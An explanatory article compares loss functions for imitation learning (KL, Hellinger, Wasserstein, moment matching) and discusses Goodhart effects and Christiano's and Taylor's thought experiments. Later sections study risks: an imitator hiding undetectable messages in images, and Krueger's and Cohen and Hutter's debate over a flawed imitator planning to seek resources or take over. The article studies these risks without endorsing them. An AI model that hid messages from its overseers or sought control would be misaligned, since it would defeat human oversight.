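# Choosing a loss for imitation learning: distances between expert and learned policies, and how they fail as targets

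## Experts, traces and the candidate distances

Imitation learning trains a system to behave like an expert, usually from recordings of the expert at work. People use it when they can demonstrate a task more easily than they can define a score for it. For example, a good driver can demonstrate a fast lap but would struggle to write a formula that rates one. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) lists uses from early self-driving cars and helicopter flight to robot control, game-playing programs and language models.

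In *A unifying, game-theoretic framework for imitation learning*, Swamy (2021) explains imitation learning with the example of a car that learns to drive around a track. An expert drives laps while cameras film the road and sensors record the wheel and pedals. Each camera image is a *situation* (most papers say "state"), and each setting of the wheel and pedals is an *action*. A recorded sequence of situations and actions is a *trace*, and its number of steps is the *horizon*, H. The expert's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. The *learner* is a second policy, usually a neural network, trained to lower a *loss*, a single number that measures how far its behaviour is from the expert's.

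Behaviour cloning, the simplest method, uses ordinary supervised learning to train a model that predicts the recorded action from the situation. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a textbook, treats it as a regression problem whose loss measures the gap between predicted and demonstrated actions. If the policy outputs probabilities, the usual choice is the log loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to the recorded action. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that policies that output a single action use regression losses instead.

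The same terms apply to language models. The situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the action's only effect is to add that token to the text. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses this correspondence to treat next-token prediction as a special case of behaviour cloning. When the expert is itself a language model, researchers call it the teacher, the learner the student, and the training distillation.

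*Control-Aware Command Generation for Asynchronous Control and Action Inference with Vision-Based Policies* (2026) gives the general form: among the available policies, choose the one that minimises D(expert, learner), where D is an unspecified measure of difference. The choice of D matters less when one of the available policies equals the expert and data are plentiful, because every true divergence is zero for an exact copy and positive for any other policy. Often no such policy exists. Rohatgi and colleagues call this misspecification, and their examples are a small student of a powerful teacher and a robot that cannot observe something its demonstrator could. The best available policy is then an inexact copy, and which one counts as best depends on D.

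### What there is to compare

The most local comparison is between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities in a single situation. On a bend with a wet kerb, for example, it measures how much their probabilities of braking, coasting and accelerating differ. This gives one number per situation, and the loss is the average of these numbers over situations.

Comparing the frequencies of situation-action pairs covers both where each policy goes and what it does there. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) describes these frequencies as how often each pair appears across infinitely many traces generated by a policy. For traces of H steps, the frequency of a pair (s, a) is (1/H) Σ Pr(situation s and action a at step t), summed over the steps t. *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues,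 2026) calls this the policy's "footprint" and mostly uses a version that gives later steps less weight. Footprints can differ a lot even where action probabilities nearly agree. For example, a learner that matches the expert everywhere on the tarmac, except for a small chance of driving onto the grass, may spend half its time on the grass if it cannot find its way back.

Whole traces carry the most information. The probability of a trace is the probability of its opening situation, times the policy's probability for each action, times the environment's probability for each next situation. Unlike a footprint, a trace keeps the order of events. For example, two drivers might meet the same obstacle once per lap. One passes it on the left on odd laps and on the right on even laps, and the other does the reverse. Over an even number of laps, their footprints are identical, but their traces always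 differ.

In *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization*, Ke, Choudhury and colleagues (2019) prove that the order of strictness holds for a large family of divergences, defined below. For each of them, the distance between trace distributions is at least as large as the distance between average footprints. They argue that imitation should match traces, but they work with footprints because the number of possible traces grows too fast for any set of demonstrations to cover. With three actions available at each step, twenty steps already allow about 3.5 billion action sequences.

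### Whose situations count

An *off-policy* loss averages D(expert at s, learner at s) over the situations s in the expert's traces. An *on-policy* loss averages the same quantity over the situations the learner reaches when it acts.

*On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* (2026), a study of distillation, varies only which model generates the training text. Both conditions use the same teacher, the same student and the same formula for comparing their next-token probabilities.

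Off-policy training can leave a learner unprepared for situations that its own mistakes create. A student language model trains on text written by someone else but, in use, continues its own text. *Self-Policy Distillation via Capability-Selective Subspace Projection* (2026) identifies this mismatch as the main limitation of the off-policy approach. *Physical AI* describes the same problem in robots, where a slightly misaligned grasp leads to camera views that no demonstration contains, so a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot runs on its own. On-policy distillation addresses this mismatch, and Song and Zheng (2026), in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*, define it as teacher guidance on text that the student generates.

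In Swamy's account, behaviour cloning needs only the recordings. Comparing whole traces also requires letting the car drive, on the track or in an accurate simulator. Comparing actions in the learner's own situations requires all of this plus an expert who will look at the learner's laps and say what they would have done at each moment. DAgger (for "dataset aggregation") repeats this last procedure over many rounds and pools all the answers.

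### The candidates

Suppose the car comes up behind a slower one. It can steer left to overtake, go straight and stay behind, or steer right to overtake. The expert chooses these actions with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, and the learner with probabilities 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. Some measures depend on how far apart two actions are, so let the steering angles be −10, 0 and +10 degrees. p(a) is the expert's probability of action a, q(a) is the learner's, Σ is a sum over the three actions, and log is the natural logarithm.

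Two old, simple losses compare one expert action with one learner action. *0-1 disagreement* is the probability that the two differ. For independent draws it equals 1 − Σ p(a)q(a), and it penalises every mismatch equally, however small. *Squared error* is the average of (a − b)², where a is the expert's action and b the learner's, so it penalises one large error far more than several small ones.

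The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergences use ratios of probabilities. *Forward KL*, Σ p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)], penalises omission, growing without limit as the learner's probability for something the expert does approaches zero. Lowering the log loss on expert traces lowers forward KL. *Reverse KL*, Σ q(a) log[q(a)/p(a)], penalises intrusion, meaning actions that the learner takes and the expert almost never would. The *maximum ratio* is the largest value of q(a)/p(a). It depends only on the action that the learner overdoes most, and its logarithm is never smaller than reverse KL.

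*Total variation* is ½ Σ |p(a) − q(a)|, and it penalises misplaced probability at a flat rate. It equals the largest difference between the probabilities the two policies give to any one event. Here that event is "overtakes", to which the expert gives 0.9 and the learner 0.3. *Squared Hellinger distance*, 1 − Σ √(p(a)q(a)), penalises lack of overlap, and it weighs a given shift of probability more heavily for an action that is rare under both policies than for a common one. Foster and colleagues, Rohatgi and colleagues, and Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026, *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*) use twice this value, so their numbers run from 0 to 2.

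*Jensen-Shannon divergence* is the average of the KL divergences of p and q from their even mixture, m(a) = ½p(a) + ½q(a). It penalises any difference that would let an observer tell the two policies apart, and it cannot exceed log 2. In generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), the observer is a discriminator trained to label situation-action pairs as the expert's or the learner's, and the learner is trained to get its own pairs labelled as the expert's. Ghasemipour and colleagues write GAIL's objective as minimising the Jensen-Shannon divergence between footprints, minus a bonus for keeping the policy varied.

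Every measure in the last three paragraphs except the maximum ratio is an f-divergence, the family in Ke and colleagues' theorem. Each has the form Σ q(a) f(p(a)/q(a)) for some convex function f. Setting f(u) to u log u gives forward KL, −log u gives reverse KL, and ½|u − 1| gives total variation. The formula doesn't account for how similar two actions are. If the expert always steers at exactly 10 degrees and the learner always at 11, total variation is 1, its maximum, Jensen-Shannon is also at its maximum, and both KL divergences are infinite. All four values would be the same if the learner always steered at 90 degrees.

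*Wasserstein distance* penalises the learner's probability in proportion to how far it lies from where the expert put it, so the learner at 11 degrees is 1 degree away. If the expert's probabilities are piles of sand to be rearranged into the learner's, a plan Γ(a, b) gives the amount of sand moved from a to b. The distance is the smallest possible total of Γ(a, b) × d(a, b), where d is a cost that the designer supplies. Zhu and colleagues recommend Wasserstein distance for this behaviour when two distributions barely overlap. They also stress that the cost is a modelling choice; a poorly chosen d will treat the wrong pairs of actions as close.

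*Moment matching* compares averages. The designer lists features f that might matter, such as speed or steering angle, and the distance is the largest gap |Σ p(a)f(a) − Σ q(a)f(a)| over the list. It penalises only differences in these averages. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) build their theory of imitation on this measure in *Of Moments and Matching*, partly because demonstrations give good estimates of averages. Moment matching is the same as total variation if the list contains every function with values between 0 and 1, and the same as Wasserstein distance if it contains every function that changes by at most 1 per degree of steering.

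| Measure | This learner | An exact copy | Possible range |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0-1 disagreement | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0 to 1 |
| Squared error (square degrees) | 118 | 178 | 0 to 400 |
| Forward KL | 0.818 | 0 | 0 to infinity |
| Reverse KL | 1.040 | 0 | 0 to infinity |
| Total variation | 0.600 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 0.219 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.208 | 0 | 0 to 0.693 |
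| Wasserstein distance (degrees) | 6 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| Moment matching, steering angle only (degrees) | 0 | 0 | 0 to 20 |
| Maximum ratio | 7 (log: 1.946) | 1 (log: 0) | 1 to infinity |

Forward KL is 0.5 log(0.5/0.2) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.7) + 0.4 log(0.4/0.1) = 0.458 − 0.195 + 0.555. Reverse KL is higher because the learner holds the line seven times as often as the expert, and reverse KL weights that action by the learner's probability of 0.7 instead of the expert's 0.1.

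In the squared-error row, a learner that mostly sits behind the slower car has a lower error than a perfect copy of the expert, because two independent draws from the expert's policy often land on opposite sides, 20 degrees apart, which makes the squared error large. A policy free to choose any angle would minimise squared error by always steering at −1 degree, the expert's average. Its error would be 89, but it would drive into the back of the car in front. 0-1 disagreement has a milder form of the same problem, with an exact copy scoring 0.58 and a driver who always goes left scoring 0.50. Neither loss is a divergence when the expert acts at random. Both avoid this problem when the expert always takes the same action in the same situation, which is the setting that Foster and colleagues use to introduce 0-1 behaviour cloning.

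The moment-matching distance depends on which features are compared. The expert and learner have the same average steering angle, so matching only that feature gives a distance of zero. Their average absolute angles are 9 and 3 degrees, so adding that feature reveals a gap of 6 degrees. This gap equals the Wasserstein distance, so no other function that changes by at most one degree per degree of steering would separate the two policies' averages further.

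These values are hard to interpret without knowing whether they were computed for a single encounter or a whole trace. If the same encounter happens ten times in a trace, with independent choices each time, forward KL for the whole trace is ten times larger, at 8.18. Squared Hellinger distance rises from 0.219 to 0.916, close to its maximum of 1. The maximum ratio rises from 7 to 7 to the tenth power, about 282 million.

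For the two KL divergences, the choice between comparing traces and comparing single actions also affects whose situations are used. Expert and learner drive in the same environment, so the environment's probabilities cancel in the ratio of their trace probabilities, leaving only the action probabilities. Forward KL between traces is therefore a sum of forward KLs in situations that the expert visits. Reverse KL between traces, as Ke and colleagues show, is H times the average reverse KL in situations that the learner visits. When comparing single actions, one can combine either KL direction with either policy's situations, and *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?* trains separate students for each combination of KL direction and source of text.

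Published methods tend to change several of these things at once. In Ghasemipour and colleagues' catalogue, behaviour cloning minimises forward KL between action probabilities in the expert's situations, while adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), another method with a discriminator, minimises reverse KL between footprints. If AIRL outperforms behaviour cloning, we can't tell from that result alone whether the improvement comes from the direction of the KL or from comparing footprints instead of action probabilities.

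### The loss as a proxy

A designer minimises one of these distances to get a car that drives like the expert in the ways that matter. Goodhart's law is the standard warning about optimising a substitute for what one wants. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that any statistical pattern found in past data "will tend to collapse" once people use it to control events. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) restates the law with two terms. The *goal* is the intended outcome, the *proxy* is the quantity measured, and a Goodhart effect occurs when optimisation destroys the statistical relationship between them. In imitation learning, the goal is behaviour that matches the expert's in the ways that matter, and the proxy is the loss measured on a finite set of traces.

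People interpret "the ways that matter" differently. Swamy and colleagues take it to mean performance, measured by a reward the learner never sees. The goal is to close the *imitation gap*, which is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's. This is why moment matching makes sense. If the learner matches the expert on every function in a list that includes the true reward, the gap is zero. A designer who wants the learner to stand in for a particular person may care about much more than one reward.

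Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. One of them, *regressional* Goodhart, requires only noise. If the proxy equals the goal plus random error, selecting for a high proxy also selects for lucky errors. For example, if true quality and error follow bell curves of equal width, a policy that looks three units better than average is expected to be only one and a half units better. Every loss estimated from a limited set of demonstrations has this problem, and they regard it as unavoidable for any inexact measure.

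*Extremal* Goodhart arises because optimisation pushes a system into regions where nobody has checked the relationship between proxy and goal. A researcher may find that lower loss goes with better laps among half-trained policies, and then train far past that range. The relationship may also be different elsewhere. For example, an off-policy loss contains no terms for the grass, so it can stay low while the car is lost there.

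In *causal* Goodhart, an intervention changes the proxy directly rather than through the goal. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is a teacher who raises scores by altering grades, without teaching the students anything. Much the same happens when a learner memorises the traces held out to measure its loss. The *adversarial* variant requires an agent with its own purposes, so it hardly applies to a model that only fits recordings. It matters more when a distance is used to restrain a system pursuing another objective.

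In 2016, Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues included the problem in their research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, calling it "robust human imitation". They thought that acting as a trusted person would, given time to think, was a plausible goal for a very capable system. So they asked for a measurable objective such that "the better a system correctly imitates a human, the better its score". In their formal version, a system A learns from a large stock of one person's past answers and must answer questions as that person would. They wanted a training method with a statistical guarantee that A's answers would eventually be reliably good.

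They considered using a discriminator, as in GAIL. If the discriminator can judge grammar but not content, A learns to write grammatical answers but has no incentive to write correct ones. This is a small example of extremal Goodhart: how human A's answers look to the discriminator is a fair measure of progress while A still makes grammatical mistakes, but stops being one once A has learned grammar. They also worried about the wording of the goal, since a system told to do what a person would have done might operate on the person's brain to find out what that was.

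The table partly answers their question. Forward KL, reverse KL and the other true divergences rank an exact copy of the expert first, but squared error and 0-1 disagreement do not when the expert sometimes acts at random. For inexact copies, we have to define "better" before we can say whether a score rises with it, and the divergences rank these copies differently. For example, the learner in the table stays behind the slower car seven times in ten, while another learner might always overtake on the right. Total variation from the expert is 0.6 for both. Reverse KL is lower for the learner that always overtakes, at 0.92 against 1.04. Forward KL is infinite for that learner because it never overtakes on the left, which the expert sometimes does.

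## Thought experiments about copies that cannot be exact

In the overtaking example, the learner could have copied the driver exactly by giving each action the right probability. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, devised a case where no exact copy is possible. He describes it in *Against mimicry*, a post from his blog on AI control published on Arbital, a former website for explaining mathematics and AI alignment.

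Christiano's post discusses a "copycat", an AI system that predicts what its user would do and then does it. He thinks the idea is better than it sounds, mainly because a copycat won't plot to take over the world unless its user would. He also answers some obvious objections. If it's unclear what the user would do in the machine's place, the user can operate the machine by remote control. If the user is bad at the task, they can use AI tools, and the copycat can imitate the person and the tools together. He has no answer to the objection that people and machines have different abilities. A machine that outperforms people in many ways may still be unable to match them in others.

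### The block-stacking robot

Christiano argues that, for many natural definitions of "best", the best copy of a person who usually succeeds at a task can be a robot that fails every time. In the example, a person is training a robot to stack blocks. The person stacks them in about three seconds in 95% of trials, and in the other 5% the pile collapses after the second block. The robot can stack the blocks too, but it needs ten seconds, whereas it can fail in a way that looks almost exactly like the person's failures.

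We can check this by sorting trials into three outcomes: a fast stack, a slow stack or a collapse. The person's probabilities are 0.95, 0 and 0.05. If the robot's failure rate is f, its probabilities are 0, 1 − f and f. The person wants f = 0, which means a robot that always stacks the blocks slowly.

The person never stacks slowly, so any slow stacking makes both reverse KL and the maximum ratio infinite. Both are finite only at f = 1, where reverse KL is log(1/0.05) = log 20, or about 3.0 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), and the maximum ratio is 20.

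Forward KL is infinite for every f because the person often does something that the robot never does, so it can't rank the robots. If the robot instead has a fixed 0.001 chance of a fast stack by luck, forward KL is 0.95 log(0.95/0.001) + 0.05 log(0.05/f). This is 6.51 nats if the robot fails as often as the person, and 6.36 if it fails whenever it isn't lucky. Slow stacks have no term in this formula and only take probability away from collapses, which the person does sometimes produce.

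If the robot fails with probability f, the squared Hellinger distance is 1 − √(0.05f), which falls as the robot fails more often, as does Jensen-Shannon divergence. Total variation is 0.95 for every f from 0.05 to 1, so it is the same for a robot that fails one time in twenty as for one that always fails.

| Measure | Always stacks slowly (f = 0) | Fails as often as the person (f = 0.05) | Always fails (f = 1) |
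| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0-1 disagreement | 1 | 0.998 | 0.950 |
| Reverse KL | infinite | infinite | 2.996 |
| Forward KL, with a 0.001 chance of a fast stack | infinite | 6.51 | 6.36 (f = 0.999) |
| Squared Hellinger distance | 1 | 0.950 | 0.776 |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.693 | 0.658 | 0.593 |
| Total variation | 1 | 0.950 | 0.950 |
| Maximum ratio | infinite | infinite | 20 |

The left-hand column shows the robot that the person wants. This robot only stacks slowly and the person never does, so their behaviour has no overlap and every measure in that column is at its maximum.

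All f-divergences give this result for the same reason. When the learner cannot produce some of the expert's outcomes, an f-divergence is lowest if the learner divides its probability among the remaining outcomes in the same proportions as the expert. (This holds because f is convex. For total variation, other divisions can give an equally low value.) The person's ratio of slow stacks to collapses is 0 to 5, so the robot puts all its probability on collapses. If the person stacked slowly in 1% of trials, the ratio would be 1 to 5 and the best copy would fail 83% of the time. The best copy would succeed more than half the time only if the person stacked slowly more often than they failed.

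Christiano gives three examples of definitions that favour constant failure, but whether each one does depends on how it is read. He says that always failing maximises the probability that the robot and the person do the same thing. This is right if their trials are independent, since that probability is then 0.05f. But if the robot could fail exactly when the person fails, f = 0.05 would give a 5% chance of a match, the same as f = 1. He also says that always failing minimises "the KL divergence", without giving a direction. This is true of reverse KL, but it is true of forward KL only if the robot has some small chance of a fast stack.

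In his other example, Christiano claims that always failing makes the robot hardest to tell apart from the person. A judge who sees the outcome of one trial, equally likely to come from either, can be right at most 97.5% of the time, both at f = 1 and at f = 0.05. Showing the judge more trials raises both figures equally. The claim does hold if the judge must state a probability and is scored by the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. Jensen-Shannon divergence measures how well a judge can do on that score, and it is lower at f = 1 than at f = 0.05.

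Comparing single movements instead of whole trials might not help either. Suppose the robot has to move slowly because it knocks the blocks over when it moves fast. If it copies each movement at the person's speed, it will stay very close to the demonstration until the pile falls.

The reason for copying the person was to get the blocks stacked, and calling the loss successful here undermines that reason. It still seems accurate to say that the robot learned the only part of the person's behaviour that it could, and that someone who wants slow stacking wants something other than imitation.

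It is harder to say how often anything like this happens in practice. A learner can fall short because its network is too small, it has too few demonstrations or its training gets stuck, but such a learner won't necessarily be able to imitate failure perfectly either. The mismatch is more likely when the expert is a person with AI tools. If designers train each new system to copy a person helped by the previous one, the standard keeps rising until a new system can't meet it.

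### Putting a cost on the difference between outcomes

Intuitively, a slow stack is closer to a fast stack than a collapse is. None of the measures in the table can represent this, but Wasserstein distance can. Let a be the distance between a fast stack and a slow one, and b the distance between a fast stack and a collapse. For f between 0.05 and 1, the Wasserstein distance is a(1 − f) + b(f − 0.05). If a is smaller than b, this is lowest at f = 0.05, and the robot stacks the blocks slowly in 95% of trials. If a is larger, it is lowest at f = 1, and the robot always fails.

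The best copy therefore depends on the cost. Suppose a designer measures the difference in seconds, and a failed attempt takes two seconds. A collapse is then six seconds from a slow stack, while a fast stack is seven seconds from it, so the best copy always fails. If the designer instead makes slowness cost 1 and a collapse cost 5, the best copy has f = 0.05. To choose these values, the designer must already know that finishing the pile matters more than finishing quickly. Even then, the robot knocks the pile over once in every twenty trials, because the person does. Always succeeding would give a distance of 1.2, while matching the person's failure rate gives 0.95.

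A designer can probably find a sensible cost function for blocks, but there is no obvious one for written answers to questions. "Take two tablets" and "take ten tablets" differ by a single word, while two good explanations of the same theorem may share hardly any sentences. Another model could estimate how similar two answers are in meaning, but its estimates would contain errors, and training would tend to make the learner exploit them. This is another case of Goodhart's law, with the cost function as the proxy.

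Christiano falls back on maximisation. The learner would maximise either a reward inferred from the demonstrations or a rater's score for how well its actions reproduce the intended behaviour. He calls this the only response that people really understand at the moment, but he would still like to repair direct imitation to avoid some of the problems that maximisation might bring.

### A judge or a probability score

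In Arbital's *Safe training procedures for human-imitators*, Jessica Taylor compares two ways to train a system to answer questions as a person would, given examples of that person's answers. One trains the imitator against a discriminator, as GAIL does. In the other, which she calls retrodiction, the imitator outputs a probability distribution over answers and receives a log score, the negative of the log loss.

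Suppose people always solve the Sudoku puzzles they are given, and the imitator can't. A discriminator can check whether a grid is correct, so it will distinguish the imitator from a person, and the designer will see that the copy is poor. The log score makes the failure much harder to see. The average log loss is forward KL plus the entropy of the person's answers, which even a perfect copy would incur because those answers vary, and the designer sees only the total. If a grid has 50 empty cells and the imitator independently gives the right digit a probability of 0.9 in each, its log loss is about 5.3 nats for the whole grid, and it gets only about one grid in 200 right. A loss of that size on a short email might come mostly from the person's variability, but on a Sudoku with one solution it comes entirely from the imitator's error.

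Taylor's other example reverses the result. A person takes photos of cat drawings, and the imitator produces similar photos with messages hidden in the image data. If the discriminator can't detect the messages, training does nothing to remove them. The log score penalizes them whether or not anyone can detect them, because giving probability to photos with messages leaves less for photos the person would take. If half of the imitator's probability goes to photos with messages and it otherwise copies the person perfectly, its loss rises by log 2, or 0.69 nats per photo. If only one photo in a hundred has a message, the loss rises by just 0.01 nats per photo.

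If some efficient program can imitate the person, an imitator can get a good score from the discriminator by running that program. Taylor knows of no such guarantee for the log score, because producing an answer can be much easier than calculating its probability. For example, a program might privately flip 100 coins and work out its answer from the results. Finding the probability of one answer may then require adding up the probabilities of about 10³⁰ coin sequences. Taylor mentions approximate methods, including variational autoencoders and importance sampling. Language models mostly avoid the problem by giving a probability for every token, but it returns when a model reasons privately before answering, since many chains of reasoning can lead to the same answer.

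Neither method helps with the block-stacking robot, because Jensen-Shannon divergence and forward KL are both lowest when the robot fails as often as it can. But a designer who used a discriminator would at least notice that the discriminator was right 97.5% of the time.

### Matching only what matters

A designer may not need to copy every aspect of a person's behaviour. Arbital's *Selective similarity metrics for imitation*, also by Taylor, considers scores that give some aspects more weight than others. In her simplest example, the person answers each question with a number. The predictor outputs a bell curve that gives high probability to the person's answers, and the imitator draws its answer from that curve. The imitator copies the average and spread of the person's answers and ignores everything else. If the person answers 0 half the time and 10 the other half, the imitator will answer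 between 2.5 and 7.5 about 38% of the time, although the person never does.

She describes a more ambitious version that uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from behaviour. The predictor outputs a reward function, and the method assumes that the person pursues this reward with some random error. Training adjusts the reward until someone pursuing it in this way would be likely to take the person's recorded actions. To imitate the person, the system then pursues the reward with the same kind of error. It copies how often the person moves between situations with particular features.

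The block-stacking robot's failure rate depends heavily on which feature it matches. Matching the success rate gives f = 0.05. Matching the average duration, again counting a collapse as two seconds, gives a robot that fails 88% of the time, because frequent quick failures bring its average down to the person's 2.95 seconds.

Taylor also suggests adding scores together. A *proper scoring rule*, such as the log score, rates probability forecasts so that no forecast scores better on average than the true probabilities. The sum of two proper scoring rules is also proper, since the true probabilities are optimal for both. A designer can therefore add a proper term for an aspect that matters without making an exact copy score worse than some other policy.

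Suppose we train the robot with the 0.001 chance of a fast stack on the log loss plus w times the squared error of the predicted success rate, where the designer chooses w. The robot's loss exceeds an exact copy's by forward KL plus w(f − 0.05)², where f is the robot's failure rate and 0.05 is the expert's. With w = 0, the loss is lowest when the robot fails every time it doesn't make a fast stack. The failure rate that minimizes the loss is about 18% with w = 1 and about 8% with w = 10. All of these scores are proper, but properness only guarantees that an exact copy gets the best expected score, and this robot can't be an exact copy, so how often it fails depends on w.

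Taylor doubts that selective scores are safe, because a system that doesn't do a task the way a person would may be doing something dangerous. She is particularly worried about systems that pursue an inferred reward, since the action that maximises a slightly wrong reward can be extreme. She would like to see whether this kind of imitation could lead to dangerous behaviour in a realistic case.

### Changing the demonstration

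Christiano's other approach is to change what the person does. Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry* explains it using a 2004 method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng. Christiano calls the human expert Hugh, the learner Arthur, and the classifier Eva. Eva looks for a weighted sum of features that separates Hugh's play from every strategy Arthur has tried. Arthur then searches for a strategy that Eva will classify as Hugh's, and the process repeats. Abbeel and Ng assume that Arthur can maximise any such weighted sum as well as Hugh can, which guarantees that Arthur can eventually match him.

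Christiano drops that assumption. Suppose Hugh and Arthur play a video game in which Hugh sometimes collects a star, and Arthur can't learn to do this. Eva may learn the rule that anyone who collects a star is human. Arthur's training then rewards it for trying to collect stars, which it can't do, and it may finish with very few points even if it could have scored as highly as Hugh.

The moment-matching distance defined earlier, which is the largest gap over a list of features, has the same problem. If the gap in stars is 1 and Arthur can't reduce it, any gap in score between 0 and 1 leaves the distance unchanged. A distance that added the gaps together would still fall as the gap in score shrank.

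Christiano's remedy is for Hugh to find out what Eva has learned and stop doing the things that distinguish his play from Eva's. If Eva has learned a weighted sum of features, he may be able to read the weights directly. He sees that stars have a large weight, so he stops collecting them and tries to score points in other ways. Eva then trains again on the new demonstrations. In harder games Hugh may struggle to play like Eva, so Christiano suggests giving him AI help, such as an avatar that moves to a given point when told to.

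Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* turns this into a general procedure. Hugh tries to make Eva mistake him for Arthur, but he must always complete the task. Arthur is trained only on whether Eva mistakes it for Hugh. Nobody needs to write down a definition of success, but Eva must be able to learn to tell success from failure. If Arthur keeps failing, Eva can use the failures to identify it, so Arthur can't match Hugh until it succeeds.

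With the blocks, Hugh would stack slowly. He always completes the task, so his demonstrations would contain only slow stacks. A robot with f = 0 would then be an exact copy, and every divergence would be zero. None of the distances gave that result on the original demonstrations, not even Wasserstein distance with a sensible cost.

The procedure can teach Arthur only what Christiano calls the intersection of the two players' abilities, the things both can do in ways Eva can't tell apart. This can be much less than either can do alone. If Hugh can move only by walking and Arthur only by crawling, the intersection includes no way of moving. Hugh also has to understand Eva's judgements well enough to act on them, so Eva must be transparent, explain itself or give him detailed feedback. The procedure takes a lot of human labour, which Christiano suggests reducing by running the comparison on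 only a few of Arthur's decisions, chosen at random or because another system flags a possible error. Hugh then works out his own action without seeing Arthur's, and Eva guesses which is which.

These proposals come without experiments to show how well they work. Christiano thinks that researchers already do something similar without saying so, by choosing tasks their systems can accomplish and methods their systems can imitate. If he is right, the block-stacking problem may be rarer in published experiments than it would be with demonstrations that nobody had adapted to the learner.

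### A slightly wrong copy of a planner

The failures described so far produce useless learners, but Krueger (2019), in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, argues that an inexact copy could also be dangerous. People plan, so a flexible model that favours simple explanations should learn to predict their decisions by learning something like their planning process. It probably won't learn that process exactly, so it could plan towards goals its designers didn't intend, and seek things such as resources or influence because they help with many goals.

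Krueger's example is a person who plans only so far ahead, or who cares only up to a point about how much they achieve. A model might learn the same planning process without the limit. Suppose the person never plans more than a week ahead, and every demonstration is a task that takes an hour. A planner with no such limit might take the same actions on all of these tasks, and then every distance measured on the traces would be zero. The two would differ only where looking more than a week ahead changes the decision.

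He is quite uncertain how much this matters. The errors may be harmless, designers may be able to choose models that can't learn to plan, and a learner without the person's background information may arrive at a very different solution anyway.

Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reply to Krueger's argument and five others that imitation learners could cause human extinction. They note that no human has ever gained total control over humanity, and that very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a very poor imitation of anyone. Training pushes the learner to become indistinguishable from people, and they expect an advanced learner to come close.

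They restate Krueger's argument in terms of simplicity. "Achieve X in the best possible way" is often a simpler idea than "achieve X as a human would", so a learner might use the simpler idea to explain some human actions. In similar situations, the learner would then pursue X in the best possible way, which might involve taking over the world to ensure X.

Cohen and Hutter reject two steps of this argument. First, they deny that the simpler idea fits the data. Even very careful human work, such as spending hours on the wording of a paper, looks nothing like taking over the world to be sure of success. They think the argument uses "competence" to mean ordinary good work when the learner explains the data, but unlimited optimisation when it acts. Second, they deny that a learner would switch between the two. A learner has to explain the whole dataset, and "people act like people, except in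 a few contexts where they act optimally" is a more complicated explanation than "people act like people". They expect an advanced algorithm to find any small change to the model that would make it fit better.

This seems a strong reply to the version of the argument in which the learner learns unlimited optimisation from ordinary human data. It is weaker against the planner with a slightly wrong horizon, because that planner may fit the demonstrations perfectly. The historical premise also has a gap, because most people who never took over the world had no means of doing so. Their behaviour is therefore weak evidence of what they would do with those means, and a loss averaged over the situations in the traces contains no information about it either.

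Suppose a learner copies a person perfectly, except that in one trace in 10,000 it does something disastrous that the person would never do. Reverse KL between traces is infinite, while forward KL is about 0.0001 nats, so training on the log loss barely penalises the behaviour. Cohen and Hutter could answer that such behaviour needs a cause, and that random errors are unlikely to add up to a competent takeover. But their point that an advanced algorithm will correct a small mistake is less reassuring when the correction improves the loss so little.

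The order in which a network learns could also matter. It might first learn that planning explains many human decisions, and only later learn the limits and habits of human planning. An earlier version of the model could therefore be unsafe even if the finished one is safe. Cohen and Hutter's argument is mostly about learners that already imitate well, so it is weaker for this intermediate period.

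Their defence also covers only systems trained purely to imitate. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2025) describe the leading language models as agents trained to earn reward, with a KL penalty that keeps them close to a model trained purely to predict.

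## Theorems on what a small distance guarantees

A designer who has trained a learner to a low loss usually wants to know how much worse than the expert it could be. With several theorems, the designer can convert a bound on a distance between the two policies into a bound on the lost reward, which is the imitation gap defined earlier. This requires knowing only the reward's range or a similar limit on it, not the reward itself.

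### From a distance to lost reward

Suppose every trace τ earns a total reward r(τ) between 0 and R, and let p(τ) and q(τ) be its probabilities under the expert and the learner. The learner's expected reward is lower than the expert's by Σ [p(τ) − q(τ)] r(τ). A trace that the learner produces more often than the expert can't increase this sum. Any other trace adds at most R times the difference between its two probabilities, and these differences add up to the total variation. So the learner's expected reward is lower by at most R times the total variation.

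This bound can't be improved without knowing more about the reward, because the reward might be R for exactly the traces that the expert produces more often than the learner. In the overtaking example, if the reward is 1 for overtaking and 0 for staying behind, the expert averages 0.9 and the learner 0.3. The difference of 0.6 equals the total variation.

The same argument works for footprints if the total reward is a sum of single-step rewards, each between 0 and 1. The lost reward is then at most H times the total variation between footprints. Ke and colleagues' theorem implies that footprints are never further apart than traces, so this bound is at least as tight as the one for traces. The footprint bound doesn't cover rewards that depend on the order of events, such as a penalty for changing lanes twice within ten seconds.

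If the reward changes by at most L per unit of distance between outcomes, the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most L times the Wasserstein distance. A moment-matching distance bounds this shortfall directly if the true reward is one of the functions whose averages the designer chose to match, and otherwise gives no bound.

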